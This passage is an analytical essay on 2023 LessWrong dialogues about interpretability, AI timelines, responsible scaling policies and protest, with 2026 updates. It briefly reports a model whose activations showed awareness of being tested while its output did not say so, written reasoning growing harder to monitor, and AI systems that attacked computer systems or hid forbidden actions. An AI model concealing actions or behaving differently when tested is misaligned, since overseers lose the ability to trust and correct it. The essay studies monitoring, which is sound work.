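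This is evidence for both sides of the argument between Segerie and Bushnaq. Bushnaq had warned that judging models from the outside would stop working as they got smarter, and in this case it did. But the remedy was far from the complete, exact description he wanted. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about his team's change of direction, Nanda (2025) stressed that simple steering of this kind had worked better than more complex methods.

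Anthropic has since developed a way to turn activations into readable text, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). The method starts with two copies of a language model. One writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. If it is close, the description must carry much of the information in the activation.

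The method helped with the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. It found cases where the model's activations indicated that it was being tested but its written output did not mention this, and the researchers checked these findings by other means. AI agents given the tool also did better than agents without it at working out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model.

In 2023, Segerie said that if DeepMind announced that it had caught a deceptive model, it would certainly not have done so by interpretability alone. Interpretability alone may still not be enough, but methods that look inside a model now find things that its words do not reveal. These methods don't meet Bushnaq's standard, because training does not directly reward descriptions for being faithful. A phrase might help the second copy rebuild an activation without meaning quite what a human reader takes it to mean.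 The approach is closest to what the sceptics recommended in the December dialogue, which was to use a model's internals in demonstrably useful ways, with or without a mechanistic explanation.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic. The team used to aim mainly to fully understand how networks work. Over the past year, it has given more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes monitors that inspect a model's activations directly, which Lindsey considers increasingly urgent to improve and deploy.

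One of Lindsey's reasons bears on Segerie's alternative, which was to monitor models by reading their reasoning in English. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey also cites incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what was happening inside the model at the time, which its written reasoning may not show.

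The two largest teams mentioned in this dispute have moved away from full reverse engineering, and the sceptics' judgement of its near-term usefulness looks right. Lindsey's reasons also support more interpretability work of other kinds, which Segerie would probably not have predicted.

#### The case for reverse engineering in 2026

Other researchers have continued with the original project. Bushnaq shares first authorship with two others on a method that Lee Sharkey explained in AXRP's *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (2025). The method divides a network's weights, instead of its neurons, into components, and searches for the division that gives the shortest description of the mechanisms at work. The method follows naturally from what Bushnaq argued in 2023, when he would not name one.

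A newer line of work challenges his view of neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argues that neurons are readable and that the field misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped find the original example of superposition in an image model. Researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in that model's last layer. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, they could easily interpret 99–100% of them.

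In 2023, Anthropic's raters scored neurons in a small language model from 0 to 14 on how easily the neurons could be explained, and the median score was 0. Bushnaq's claim that nothing showed neurons to be the right units therefore fit the evidence at the time. From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, a much larger and newer model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately, and that another 7% have two related functions. Many neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things turn out to have started with one idea and expanded from it. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

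A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that neurons are sparse, meaning that only a limited part of their activity matters, and that short descriptions can predict when they will fire. If this holds up, Nanda was right in 2023 that models have real structure, but may have been wrong that researchers would have to undo superposition to see it.

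It would not yet answer Greenblatt and Shlegeris's objection that a neuron can have a good label and still do something more specific that the label misses, as they said about the French neuron. The test they discussed with Nanda still applies, which is to replace the neurons with their descriptions and measure how much of the model's performance remains. Bushnaq's test is harder to pass. He said people would know they understood a language model when they could write one in Python without training it.

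## Dialogues on AI timelines, company safety policies and advocacy

Researchers' estimates of when AI will be able to do most human work affect nearly every other choice they make. Someone who expects this in forty years has time to train students, but someone who expects it in four needs research that pays off within two. In November 2023, Habryka spent three hours writing a dialogue with three forecasters whose estimates were decades apart. Other dialogues from around the same time were about whether to rely on AI companies' promises to stop building dangerous systems, and whether to protest outside the companies' offices.

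### Three dates for the same event

*AI Timelines* began with the question of when AI systems would be able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. Daniel Kokotajlo, who then worked at OpenAI, gave a median of four years (about 2027). Ajeya Cotra, of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave 13 years (about 2036), and Ege Erdil, of the research group Epoch, gave 40 (about 2063). The question is only about what AI could do, so people might still hold these jobs after AI becomes able to do them.

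Habryka had also asked when humanity or its descendants would use 1,000 times as much energy as now. Erdil said he was generally sceptical of arguments that lead to wild conclusions, and he considered this conclusion wild. Kokotajlo thought this scepticism was a worse guide to the truth than building models and debating them. Unsure how to make progress on this crux, he suggested returning to the question about jobs. Erdil agreed but said the same scepticism affected his answer there.

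Readers of *AI Timelines* debated the energy question in the comments. One put the probability of a thousandfold increase within 10 to 20 years below 0.1%, because it would take ten doublings and the fastest doubling in the reader's historical figures took 18 years, from 1960 to 1978. Others replied that these figures describe an economy run by humans, while the argument is about one that superintelligent AIs have designed to grow much faster. The readers didn't settle this dispute, which Kokotajlo and Erdil had put aside.

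### Where Cotra and Kokotajlo differed

Cotra and Kokotajlo both base their forecasts on computing power, or "compute". They estimate how much compute it would take to train an AI with the relevant abilities, reduce that amount to account for better algorithms, and work out when somebody will be able to afford it. Cotra had drafted a well-known report using this method, and the researcher Tom Davidson had extended the method to include AI speeding up its own development.

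Habryka asked each participant to guess which of their beliefs the others most disagreed with. Kokotajlo guessed that he and Cotra disagreed about how much compute was necessary. His estimate was a few factors of ten lower than hers, partly because he gave less weight to comparisons with the human brain. He also doubted that AI would need much training on tasks with slow feedback, such as running a company, where it may take months to find out whether something is working, rather than the second it takes when balancing a broom. Cotra's original model had assumed a lot of training on slower tasks. Kokotajlo thought 100 trillion very short examples might be enough, plus at most 100 million tasks lasting a million seconds (about 12 days) each.

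Cotra replied that she now agreed with him on both points. The guess was out of date, and an essay attacking her report would have repeated it at length.

She still expected more delay than Kokotajlo did, for three reasons. Language models were poor at *in-context learning*, picking up a new skill from a few examples without further training. They also behaved erratically on strange or hostile inputs. Finally, turning an impressive model into something useful took a lot of tedious work, which the participants called "schlep". In 2021, she had pictured the kind of products that arrived only in 2023.

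Kokotajlo fully conceded the last point, saying he had been wrong to assume that at least one company would pursue the fastest route to AGI "with gusto". But he thought schlep would delay AGI by only a few years. He suspected that he and Cotra agreed about what each obstacle was but disagreed about how big it was, and she thought this was basically right.

#### Why 25% and 50% looked like nine years

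Habryka then suggested a reason their medians were so far apart. In 2023, AI companies could still train much larger models just by spending more. Within a few years they would reach the limits of the world's chip supply and have to wait for new factories. An AI that could be built within those limits would arrive soon, while one that needed more chips could take much longer.

Cotra gave about a 25% chance that AI would be able to replace the remote jobs within three or four years, by the time a training run cost tens of billions of dollars. Kokotajlo thought this was more likely than not. Their probabilities differed by roughly a factor of two, but his median fell before the slowdown and hers after it, so comparing only the medians would overstate their disagreement.

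Cotra found the gap between 25% and 50% hard to argue about because the two are "literally one bit of evidence" apart. The exact figure is about 1.6 bits, since moving from 25% to 50% takes evidence that is three times as likely if Kokotajlo is right as if he is wrong. Her point still holds, because two careful people can easily differ by that much without being able to say why.

They made more progress on how to allow for delays. Cotra thought Kokotajlo's timetable left little room for Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you take Hofstadter's law into account. Erdil thought the same about Cotra's timetable. Kokotajlo said he would add about three years for this, while the other two seemed to multiply their estimates instead.

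In his defence, he argued that people underestimate delays when they imagine a series of steps, but not when they extend a trend. For example, nobody expects solar power to grow at half its usual rate because projects overrun. He could easily imagine AGI in 2025, two years away, and had already doubled that to four years to get his median of 2027. He was open to adding a few more years but thought adding 15 was very implausible.

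### Erdil's doubts about the model

Erdil did not have a rival model. He gave a 50% chance that in 30 years he would think Davidson's model had captured most of what mattered. In that case, he would more or less agree with Cotra. If not, he saw no other clear path to AGI and expected it to take much longer.

That is enough to produce a median of 40 years. Suppose the model gives an 85% chance of success within 40 years and Erdil's alternative gives 15%. Weighting them equally gives an overall chance of 0.5 × 85% + 0.5 × 15%, or 50%. Erdil and Cotra could therefore agree on everything in the model and still give medians 27 years apart.

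Cotra thought he should trust the model more, because the people who had predicted when AI would get interesting had mostly looked at compute. She said one of them, the roboticist Hans Moravec, was "looking super good right now". Erdil, who knew the prediction only second-hand, understood that in 1988 Moravec had expected AI comparable to the human brain by about 2010. If such AI arrived in 2037, near Cotra's median, it would have taken 49 years instead of 22.

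Erdil explained his caution with an example. He had once thought an upper bound in Cotra's report was solid, but later noticed a correction he had missed. The correction turned out not to matter, but it could have. He saw no reason to trust his own reasoning as much as the other two seemed to trust theirs. This was probably the deepest disagreement in the dialogue, and none of the participants proposed a way to test it.

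In Erdil's median scenario, training runs would grow for another five to ten years and then hit supply limits. AI might win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad within five years. Within ten, individual AI companies might earn around $30 billion a year, and the industry would be valuable in the way today's tech industry is, without transforming the economy. AI would help engineers without replacing them. It might lose track of long tasks, fail to debug complicated code, or have worse intuitions than people about which research to pursue.

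Kokotajlo asked what would happen in this world after 2030 that would take another 30 years. "Why 30 years and not 300? Indeed, why not 3?" Erdil answered candidly that he was mostly giving the betting odds he would accept on intuition, which gave Kokotajlo little to argue with. He thought there was a one in three chance that it would take more than 75 years, and a one in five chance that it would take more than 175.

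Some of Erdil's evidence was easier to check. He had read that GPT-4 could not play noughts and crosses, and worried that similar gaps would appear when companies tried to replace workers with it. One reader posted a game in which GPT-4 did fine, but another had spent an hour trying and failing to get it to play perfectly.

### Learning something entirely new

The most promising candidate for a crux was about *transfer*, the ability to use what you learned in one setting in a very different one. Cotra pointed out that humans can run companies with brains that evolved to hunt antelope on the savannah. Language models had nothing like this ability.

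One participant proposed a test in which a company trains an AI on platform games, adventures and visual novels, then gives it a first-person shooter, a type of game it has never seen. After an hour of practice in the AI's subjective time, it plays decently. Erdil said that if he saw this in 2025, he would probably update substantially. Habryka's summary at the end of the dialogue, which all three approved, adds that Erdil would move towards Cotra's dates and Cotra towards Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo did not consider such transfer a crux for himself.

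Erdil and Cotra disagreed about whether AI could speed up AI research without much improvement in transfer. Neither expected transfer to improve much over the next few years, so whether it would improve doesn't explain their disagreement, although it looks like a double crux.

Cotra thought it could, and compared future AI to a grizzly bear, which is born with an instinct for catching salmon. If a company trained an AI directly on machine-learning engineering, the AI could be excellent at that job but very bad at learning an unfamiliar one. She expected some awkward gaps to remain, so she found Erdil's scenario plausible and gave a 15% probability to it or something even calmer. Erdil thought gaps of this kind would probably stop AI from taking over the research. This claim was narrower than their original question, and companies would eventually test it.

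### A scenario with odds attached

Near the end of the dialogue, Kokotajlo wrote a short story in six stages and asked the others how likely they would consider "AGI by 2027" after each one. Stage 0 is the situation on the day they wrote the dialogue. He didn't offer the story as a forecast, and his median was a year or so later.

| Stage | Date in the story | What has happened | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
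|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | November 2023 | Nothing yet | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 1 | Early 2024 | A model better than GPT-4 can also read a screen and use a mouse and keyboard | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| 2 | Mid-2024 | Its makers train it to work in the background as a general assistant | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| 3 | Early 2025 | A bigger model plays board games and some video games decently at the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
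| 4 | Mid-2025 | Millions treat a model as a co-worker, and researchers at AI companies are about twice as productive | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| 5 | Early 2026 | The next model does basically all the work of AI research inside the company | 95% | 87% | 95% |
| 6 | Mid-2026 | Superintelligent AGI | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Cotra's numbers rise fairly evenly because she found the whole story plausible and was mainly unsure how much extra scale or schlep each stage would take. Erdil's hardly change until stage 5, where they jump from 30% to 95%. That jump multiplies his odds by about 44, while the same stage roughly doubles the odds of the other two.

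Another participant was surprised by this, since someone who thought AGI was decades away might be expected to want several more years even after AI began doing research. But Erdil had taken "all the work" to mean running the whole company. If the AI could do the research but none of the company's other jobs, he might hardly update. He didn't expect to see such an AI, whereas Cotra thought it was the most likely kind.

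Erdil thought an AI that could automate research would almost certainly be able to do everything else, and Cotra did not. Their earlier discussion of bears and antelope had only approached this disagreement, but the numbers made it clear within a few minutes, before Cotra had to leave.

Kokotajlo and others later ran the exercise several times with other people. Participants said that having to write out their own median scenario was more valuable than the discussion, so later versions focused on writing. A similar tool could ask each person for a scenario and a column of odds before the conversation.

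Kokotajlo and Erdil found a better test over dinner. Kokotajlo is a philosopher who has many ideas for machine-learning experiments but doesn't write code. He expected AI assistants to be able to build and run most of these experiments for him within four years, while Erdil thought they probably wouldn't be able to within 15. Kokotajlo wrote in the comments that Erdil would move towards his position if it happened within four years, and that he would move towards Erdil's if it didn't. He asked Erdil to confirm this.

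### How the forecasters had moved by 2025

Greenblatt reviewed the dialogue just over a year later and thought that most of its cruxes were still unresolved. Kokotajlo's story looked somewhat too fast for 2024, and Erdil's median world looked much too slow. OpenAI's revenue was about $4 billion in 2024, and if it kept tripling every year, it would pass $30 billion in 2026, about seven years earlier than Erdil had guessed. AI systems also looked likely to reach the gold medal standard at the Olympiad in 2025, and they did.

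Cotra's timelines had shortened substantially. After the dialogue, she had helped fund tests made up of tasks that take experts between 15 minutes and a few hours. She had expected AI agents to master them within two to three years, but they were on course to do so in 12 to 18 months. Her new estimate was close to Greenblatt's, which was roughly the geometric mean of her and Kokotajlo's earlier estimates, or about seven years on their 2023 figures.

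In one respect, progress had been slower than she expected. She had thought that by then an assistant would be booking her flights and doing simple shopping. If that had come true as well, she wrote in a comment thread, her dates would have been the same as Kokotajlo's. He replied that he had never expected useful assistants until a year or two before superintelligence, so he learned little from their absence.

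Erdil shortened his median timeline from 40 years to 30, mainly because of the revenue figures. He thought AI's progress at staying coherent over long tasks was still roughly on trend. Kokotajlo kept his estimate of 2027.

### The evidence from 2026

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, now has the best evidence on these questions. It measures a model's ability by its *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

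One reader of the dialogue had argued that AI would not replace remote workers until it could finish a software project that takes a skilled person a week, and that it lacked the long-term memory and exploratory way of working this requires. If a working week is 40 hours, models were two thirds of the way to that length by November 2026 and on course to reach it in about two months. Models that complete half of such projects still can't do the job reliably, but the reader had expected the whole approach to fail.

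Even people who had already shortened their forecasts were surprised. Cotra, who had joined METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, Cotra (2026) explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours, up from about five for the previous model. The 12-hour estimate was very rough, with a range of 5 to 66 hours, because METR had nearly run out of tasks hard enough to tell the best models apart. The November figure of 27 hours comes from a different set of tasks, so it doesn't show how close her January prediction was.

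#### Erdil's three weaknesses

Two of the weaknesses Erdil listed in 2023 have largely disappeared. Models that complete day-long software tasks can evidently keep track of what they are doing and fix complicated code. Kokotajlo's side of the dinner agreement also looks right, a year before the deadline.

Erdil also worried about judgement, and he has a better case there. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had models design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can train a model on millions of problems whose answers a computer can check, but they can't as easily train it to choose a research direction.

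Models became excellent at the work that companies trained them on but lagged on work that requires more general judgement, which looks a lot like Cotra's grizzly bear. She and Erdil had disagreed about whether such a lopsided AI could still speed up AI research.

#### Has lopsided AI sped up research?

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access and then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but outsiders can't check most of the reasons for them.

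*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising. METR guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration. The update comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Kokotajlo helped write it. The group converts METR's figures into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of its own model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November.

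If METR's estimate is right, Cotra and Kokotajlo have won the argument with Erdil about whether AI needs human-like transfer to accelerate research. The estimate also bears on Habryka's confusion in the dialogue about how extra AI engineers would help much if most progress came from compute. Kokotajlo answered that his team at OpenAI could go about ten times faster with AI engineers, even without more chips. Cotra thought "10x is a lot" and expected a gradual build-up while companies learned to use the new systems.

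Davidson, whose model they were all using, takes up the question in *Updates from METR report* (2026). He argues that the doubling in speed counts against the strongest claims that compute would be a bottleneck, since more AI labour produced it without running into that limit. But he thinks the bottleneck could still appear later. A twofold speed-up fits Cotra's gradual build-up and doesn't yet show that Kokotajlo's tenfold speed-up is possible.

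#### Back to the six stages

Kokotajlo eventually returned to the comments and judged that the world had roughly reached stage 4, some months later than in his story, except that no model really learned continuously from its users yet. One person replied that the world was at stage 4 in some ways and stage 3 in others, and a commenter asked whether the description of stage 4 was true of people who don't write code.

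By their own numbers, stage 4 should have taken Kokotajlo to 90%, Cotra to 75% and Erdil to 30%. Erdil replied that he was below 30% and couldn't remember how he had read the description, but must have pictured something more impressive. During the dialogue he had warned that the stages were too vague for anyone to tell later whether they had happened, and he noted that this prediction had come true. He said his other predictions had been consistently too pessimistic about progress because he was hedging against scaling no longer working. The world now looked to him like one he would have placed at the 75th to 80th percentile in 2023.

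Erdil had given the compute model a 50% chance of being broadly right. Three years of evidence have favoured it, which is a fair answer to a disagreement nobody had known how to test. His caution was still reasonable, because he had given a real probability to a fast outcome like this one.

By the end of 2025, Kokotajlo had pushed back his dates and did not expect an "automated coder" until late 2029. This is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than give it up. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, brought that date forward to mid-2028. After METR's assessment of Anthropic, he and his co-authors all expected an AI that could replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, and gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. Even the top of that range is below the 90% he had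 attached to stage 4, but stage 4 arrived late, leaving less of the period up to 2027. His 2023 median of four years still falls inside the range that he and his colleagues now consider likely.

Their forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. In 2023, Kokotajlo had similarly assumed that governments and companies would not delay AI by more than a year. He offered to defend the assumption if it turned out to be a crux, but the conversation moved to other topics.

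### Promises to stop

Several companies were then being urged to include such a delay in their rules. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) defines an RSP as a policy that specifies what level of AI ability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when continuing would be too dangerous until those protections improve. METR described RSPs as a first step and expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient.

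In the launch thread for dialogues, Habryka asked for someone to discuss responsible scaling policies with him, and Greenblatt took up the offer in *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*. Greenblatt suggested topics including whether companies would follow through on the policies, whether the timing of a pause matters, and how far current techniques could reduce the risk of an AI takeover. He added "Is this a crux?" to the last of these.

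*Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* argues for responsible scaling policies (RSPs) on the grounds that even a preliminary one, like Anthropic's, makes protective measures urgent and raises the chance of a pause if the company can't get them ready in time. It also calls for regulation, since some companies would never adopt the policies voluntarily. Greenblatt agreed with most of the post, but he called Anthropic's policy "basically an RSP IOU on the most important questions", which he thought was probably acceptable.

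Greenblatt also wondered whether it was a mistake to cover AI takeover and misuse in one policy. He wasn't very worried about the dangers at ASL-3, the third of Anthropic's safety levels. But some precautions against misuse might also help against a model that tried to seize power.

Habryka's main complaint, made in another comment thread, was that Anthropic's policy never stated when the company would stop scaling. Anthropic promised to put certain safety measures in place before scaling further, but it was confident that it could do so, so the promise didn't establish what would make it stop.

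Both men thought the hardest questions were unanswered. They disagreed about the value of a promise to answer them later. That value depends heavily on whether companies follow through, which was on Greenblatt's list.

AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reports that Anthropic has delayed training its next model and introduced a 14-day wait before using new models to improve AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay would last at least six weeks and that no incident had prompted it. OpenAI has also called for a slower pace but has made no concrete commitments.

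Anthropic, a leading company, has been willing to slow down, which people who distrusted the whole idea might not have expected. But it chose the timing itself, and slowed down for much less than the year that Kokotajlo had allowed for. The original idea was that companies would say beforehand which results would make them stop, so that outsiders could hold them to it, and Habryka's complaint on that point still applies. Lifland and colleagues believe that companies are not on track to align an AI that can replace their researchers, and want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

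### Protest

In 2023, some people were already campaigning for a pause. An Anthropic researcher argued at the time that they had no coherent policy to propose, and that good RSPs would give them one. The LessWrong user jacobjacob was unsure what to think of protests, and invited two people he thought would have "thoughtful and perhaps disagreeing perspectives".

*Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*, written with jacobjacob, brought together Elmore, an independent organiser of protests for an AI pause, and Miles, a YouTuber who explains AI safety. One protest they discussed, which both had attended, took place at Meta's building in San Francisco on 29 September 2023. It opposed "irreversible proliferation", the release of AI models that nobody can recall once others have copied them.

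This was a sensible pair for an undecided organiser, since both could describe what a protest is like, but it was less suitable for testing whether protests do any good. Two people who have protested outside the same building probably agree that protesting is sometimes worthwhile, which leaves them to discuss how and when to do it. jacobjacob could have got a sharper disagreement by inviting an AI safety researcher who thought protests would make companies stop listening.

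Many LessWrong users had doubts of that kind. The curator of the dialogue between Elmore and Miles thought that users tended to find advocacy distasteful and that much of this was bias, but also saw real arguments against it, including the danger that campaigning would damage the community's habits of careful reasoning. The curator hoped for another dialogue that would start from "okay, how can we make this work?" and deal with those costs. That would be useful to readers who had already decided to campaign, but those who hadn't would still need to hear from someone who thought the costs were too high.

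One reader admired Elmore for continuing despite hostile reactions and what Miles had called "lonely dissent". This kind of personal knowledge is hard to get from an essay on strategy, but readers can't use it to judge whether the strategy works.

### Who was missing

None of these conversations included anyone who led an AI company. Kokotajlo was the only participant who worked at one, and that limited what he could say. He hesitated to explain in detail how researchers might overcome the weaknesses of current algorithms, although his confidence rested partly on those ideas. He suggested that one of the other participants sketch what a company racing to AGI would build by 2030, because they had no secrets to keep. Bushnaq's debate with Segerie had been limited in the same way.

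The discussion of RSPs would have gained even more from including a senior Anthropic employee. Habryka wanted to know what would make Anthropic stop, and Greenblatt could only give his own reading of the company's policy. Readers would have learned something from a senior employee's answer, or even from a refusal to answer. But company leaders have good reasons to decline such invitations, since any written concession might turn up in a newspaper or a lawsuit.

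People who doubt that AI is especially dangerous were missing too. Erdil, the most sceptical participant in the timelines dialogue, thought there was an even chance of AI that could do nearly all remote work within 40 years. The participants never had to defend the assumption that such systems would transform the world once they existed.

In the comments, Cotra reported hearing from the journalist Tim Lee, people at a Washington policy institute and *AI Snake Oil* that AI would take much longer to affect the world because it was too unreliable and risky for companies to use. She dismissed this at first but took it more seriously by 2025, partly because she still got better answers from a search engine than from AI. Kokotajlo remained unconvinced and pointed out that AI companies were already using AI heavily for their own coding.

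It was a good argument, but Cotra was making it on behalf of people who weren't in the dialogue. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI Snake Oil*, was not surprised when METR found in 2026 that models were still weak at open-ended tasks. If someone like Kapoor had filled in a column of Kokotajlo's table in 2023, readers could now check at which stage that person expected progress to stall.

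## Did dialogues state cruxes more sharply than essays and replies?

People on LessWrong use "crux" for precise claims and also for vague worries, so counting the word would not answer this question. It is better to look at single statements, wherever they appear. A statement counts as a sharp crux if it meets four conditions:

1. It concerns one claim, which someone could reject while accepting the claims around it.
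2. It makes clear whose view depends on the claim, and which way that view would move.
3. The person in question wrote it or agreed to it.
4. It makes clear what evidence would bear on the claim.

Ana meets all four conditions by writing that she would stop supporting the training course if fewer than ten of last year's students had gone into alignment, and by suggesting that they ask the students. If Ben writes that Ana only likes the course because her friends teach it, he fails the third condition unless she agrees. If Ana writes "I'd change my mind if the course turned out to be bad", she fails the fourth, because Ben still doesn't know what to look for.

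A single sharp statement of a crux is a fair unit for comparing formats, because an essayist can produce one alone. It falls short of a double crux, which both people have to accept.

### An essay, its replies and a debate

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie published the essay *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* in August 2023 and debated Bushnaq in public on the same subject that September. The source for the debate is a transcript of a spoken event, so it is only a rough stand-in for a written dialogue, but it lets us compare how one person argued about interpretability in both formats.

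The essay answers Neel Nanda's list of twenty ways interpretability might make AI safer. Segerie's main objection was that whatever you want to do with interpretability, you can probably do better without it. He admitted that he overstated his claims on purpose so that readers would disagree with him about precise points. The essay is about 52,000 characters long, or 79,000 with its appendix and notes, while the dialogue *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability* is about 35,000.

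On one reading of the essay, its main replies and the debate, eight statements come close to passing. Each concerns a single claim and describes the speaker's own view, so the statements differ only on the second and fourth conditions. "Partly" means that the speaker gave the claim as a reason without saying what he would think if it were false.

| Claim | Who and where | How his view would move | Evidence |
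|---|---|---|---|
| AI models will need to write out their reasoning for the foreseeable future | Segerie, essay | Partly | Yes |
| If DeepMind caught a deceptive model today, it would not have used interpretability alone | Segerie, essay and debate | No | Yes |
| Interpretability is the best route to a principled understanding of deep learning | Ngo, reply | Partly | No |
| Researchers can explain randomly chosen parts of a model reasonably well | Greenblatt, reply | Yes | Yes |
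| People can avoid catastrophes from misuse and gross negligence | Segerie, reply | Yes | No |
| Networks that cope with new data have short descriptions | Bushnaq, debate | Partly | Yes |
| There are no shortcuts to aligning an AI much smarter than people | Bushnaq, debate | Partly | No |
| People could understand a network's short description | Segerie, debate | Partly | No |

Only Greenblatt's statement passes outright, and he made it in a comment. If "partly" counts as a pass, three pass, one each from the essay, the replies and the debate. Another reader might mark a few of these differently, but it would be hard to conclude that the debate clearly did best.

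#### The sharpest statement was in a comment

Greenblatt's comment is about 120 words long. He thought mechanistic interpretability was very far from the ambitious success it would need to be useful, because researchers chose which parts of a model to explain, and even then a model that relied on their explanations usually performed worse than a far smaller one. He would think the field was much closer if researchers got acceptable performance on randomly chosen parts, even if the work was extremely laborious.

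Anyone who disagreed with him could therefore test his claim by picking parts of a model at random, replacing each with its explanation and measuring how well the model still worked.

In another comment he said that very ambitious success would mean explaining 90% of the optimisation that went into a part. Roughly, an AI rebuilt from such explanations would be as good as one trained with 90% of the original compute. He expected this to mean explaining well over 99% of the loss.

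A simple calculation reconciles those two percentages. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute improves the loss by the same amount, and getting from a useless model to the finished one takes six such increases.

- With a thousandth of the compute, a model has had three of the six increases, so it shows half of the total improvement.
- With 90% of the compute, a model is short by log₁₀(1/0.9), or about 0.046 of one increase. It shows about 99.2% of the improvement.

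Explaining half of the loss can therefore mean explaining very little of what training achieved. Greenblatt's example was a study of curve detectors, which are neurons in an image model. The study explained about 50% of the loss, which he thought was probably well under 10% of the optimisation.

He also estimated that a full explanation of a model with a trillion parameters would take at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. In the debate, Segerie doubted whether people could understand a network's short description, but didn't quantify that doubt.

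#### What Shah got Segerie to say

Rohin Shah, replying for himself and not Google DeepMind, noticed that two of Segerie's objections apply to any method for building aligned models, not just interpretability. One was that the research could help people build more powerful AI. The other was that if developers train a model to look good to a tool, it may learn to fool the tool. Shah suspected that Segerie really wanted a very long pause in AI development, in which case he should have called the essay "against almost every theory of impact of alignment".

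In the comments on *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Segerie granted that he thought most alignment work was less important than governance work. He had picked interpretability partly as a narrow target to practise his writing on. He also said he would be happy to put more effort into alignment again once people were sure of avoiding catastrophes from misuse and gross negligence.

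The essay does mention coordination between countries and companies, mostly towards the end. But answering all its technical points would hardly have changed Segerie's priorities, and Shah's comment made this clear in a few paragraphs. Bushnaq had an hour and spent most of it on whether reverse engineering was feasible.

#### A claim that lost precision in conversation

In the essay's appendix, Segerie wrote that he was confident models would need to reason in writing for the foreseeable future, so interpretability was "not 'urgent' research". He thought a related hypothesis, that the first human-level AIs would do their important thinking in readable English, had about a 60% chance of being true, and he called for experiments to test it. The person who proposed the hypothesis had given it 20%.

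In his closing remarks to Bushnaq, Segerie said that if the hypothesis held, people could plausibly still monitor even slightly superhuman systems. He did not suggest testing the hypothesis or say how likely it was, so readers of the transcript alone would not learn how much weight he put on it. Bushnaq had no time to answer.

At the end of 2024 he still thought the hypothesis was more likely right than not.

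#### What the debate did better

Bushnaq could reject a bad paraphrase on the spot, and did so twice. That was harder for one critic in the essay's comments, who wished Segerie had been more careful and said his claims mixed sensible arguments, unjustified assertions and "weird strawmen". The critic also objected to arguments of the form "I don't see how X", since nobody sees how to do X until someone invents a way.

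A researcher whom Segerie had quoted on the difficulty of detecting deception with interpretability made a related complaint. Segerie had quoted the researcher accurately but left out their view that every other method was even harder. In a conversation, the researcher could have added this immediately.

In the debate, Bushnaq used singular learning theory to answer a doubt Segerie had just raised, and the argument impressed Segerie. The theory also appears in the comments on Segerie's essay, but there it is part of a technical discussion about which theories of deep learning deserve more attention.

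In the comments below the transcript, one reader doubted that language models would compress much, because ordinary training does little to force them to. The reply was that training favours simple solutions even without extra pressure. The reader accepted this but pointed out that a model might shrink from an effective size of a trillion parameters to 100 million and still be far too big for anyone to understand. Segerie had raised a similar doubt without giving a number. The reader also thought that adding explicit pressure towards simplicity during training would reduce the effective size, which researchers could test.

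### How a dialogue used Greenblatt's comment

Greenblatt repeated his standard in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* that December. This time Nanda could reply, and he said that accepting the 99% threshold would make him less optimistic about the field.

Nanda's statement meets the first three conditions of the test. It also comes close to the fourth, because the participants had compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 to estimate how much an explanation could leave out. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, the sceptics also set out to identify research projects whose success would make them substantially more positive about the field.

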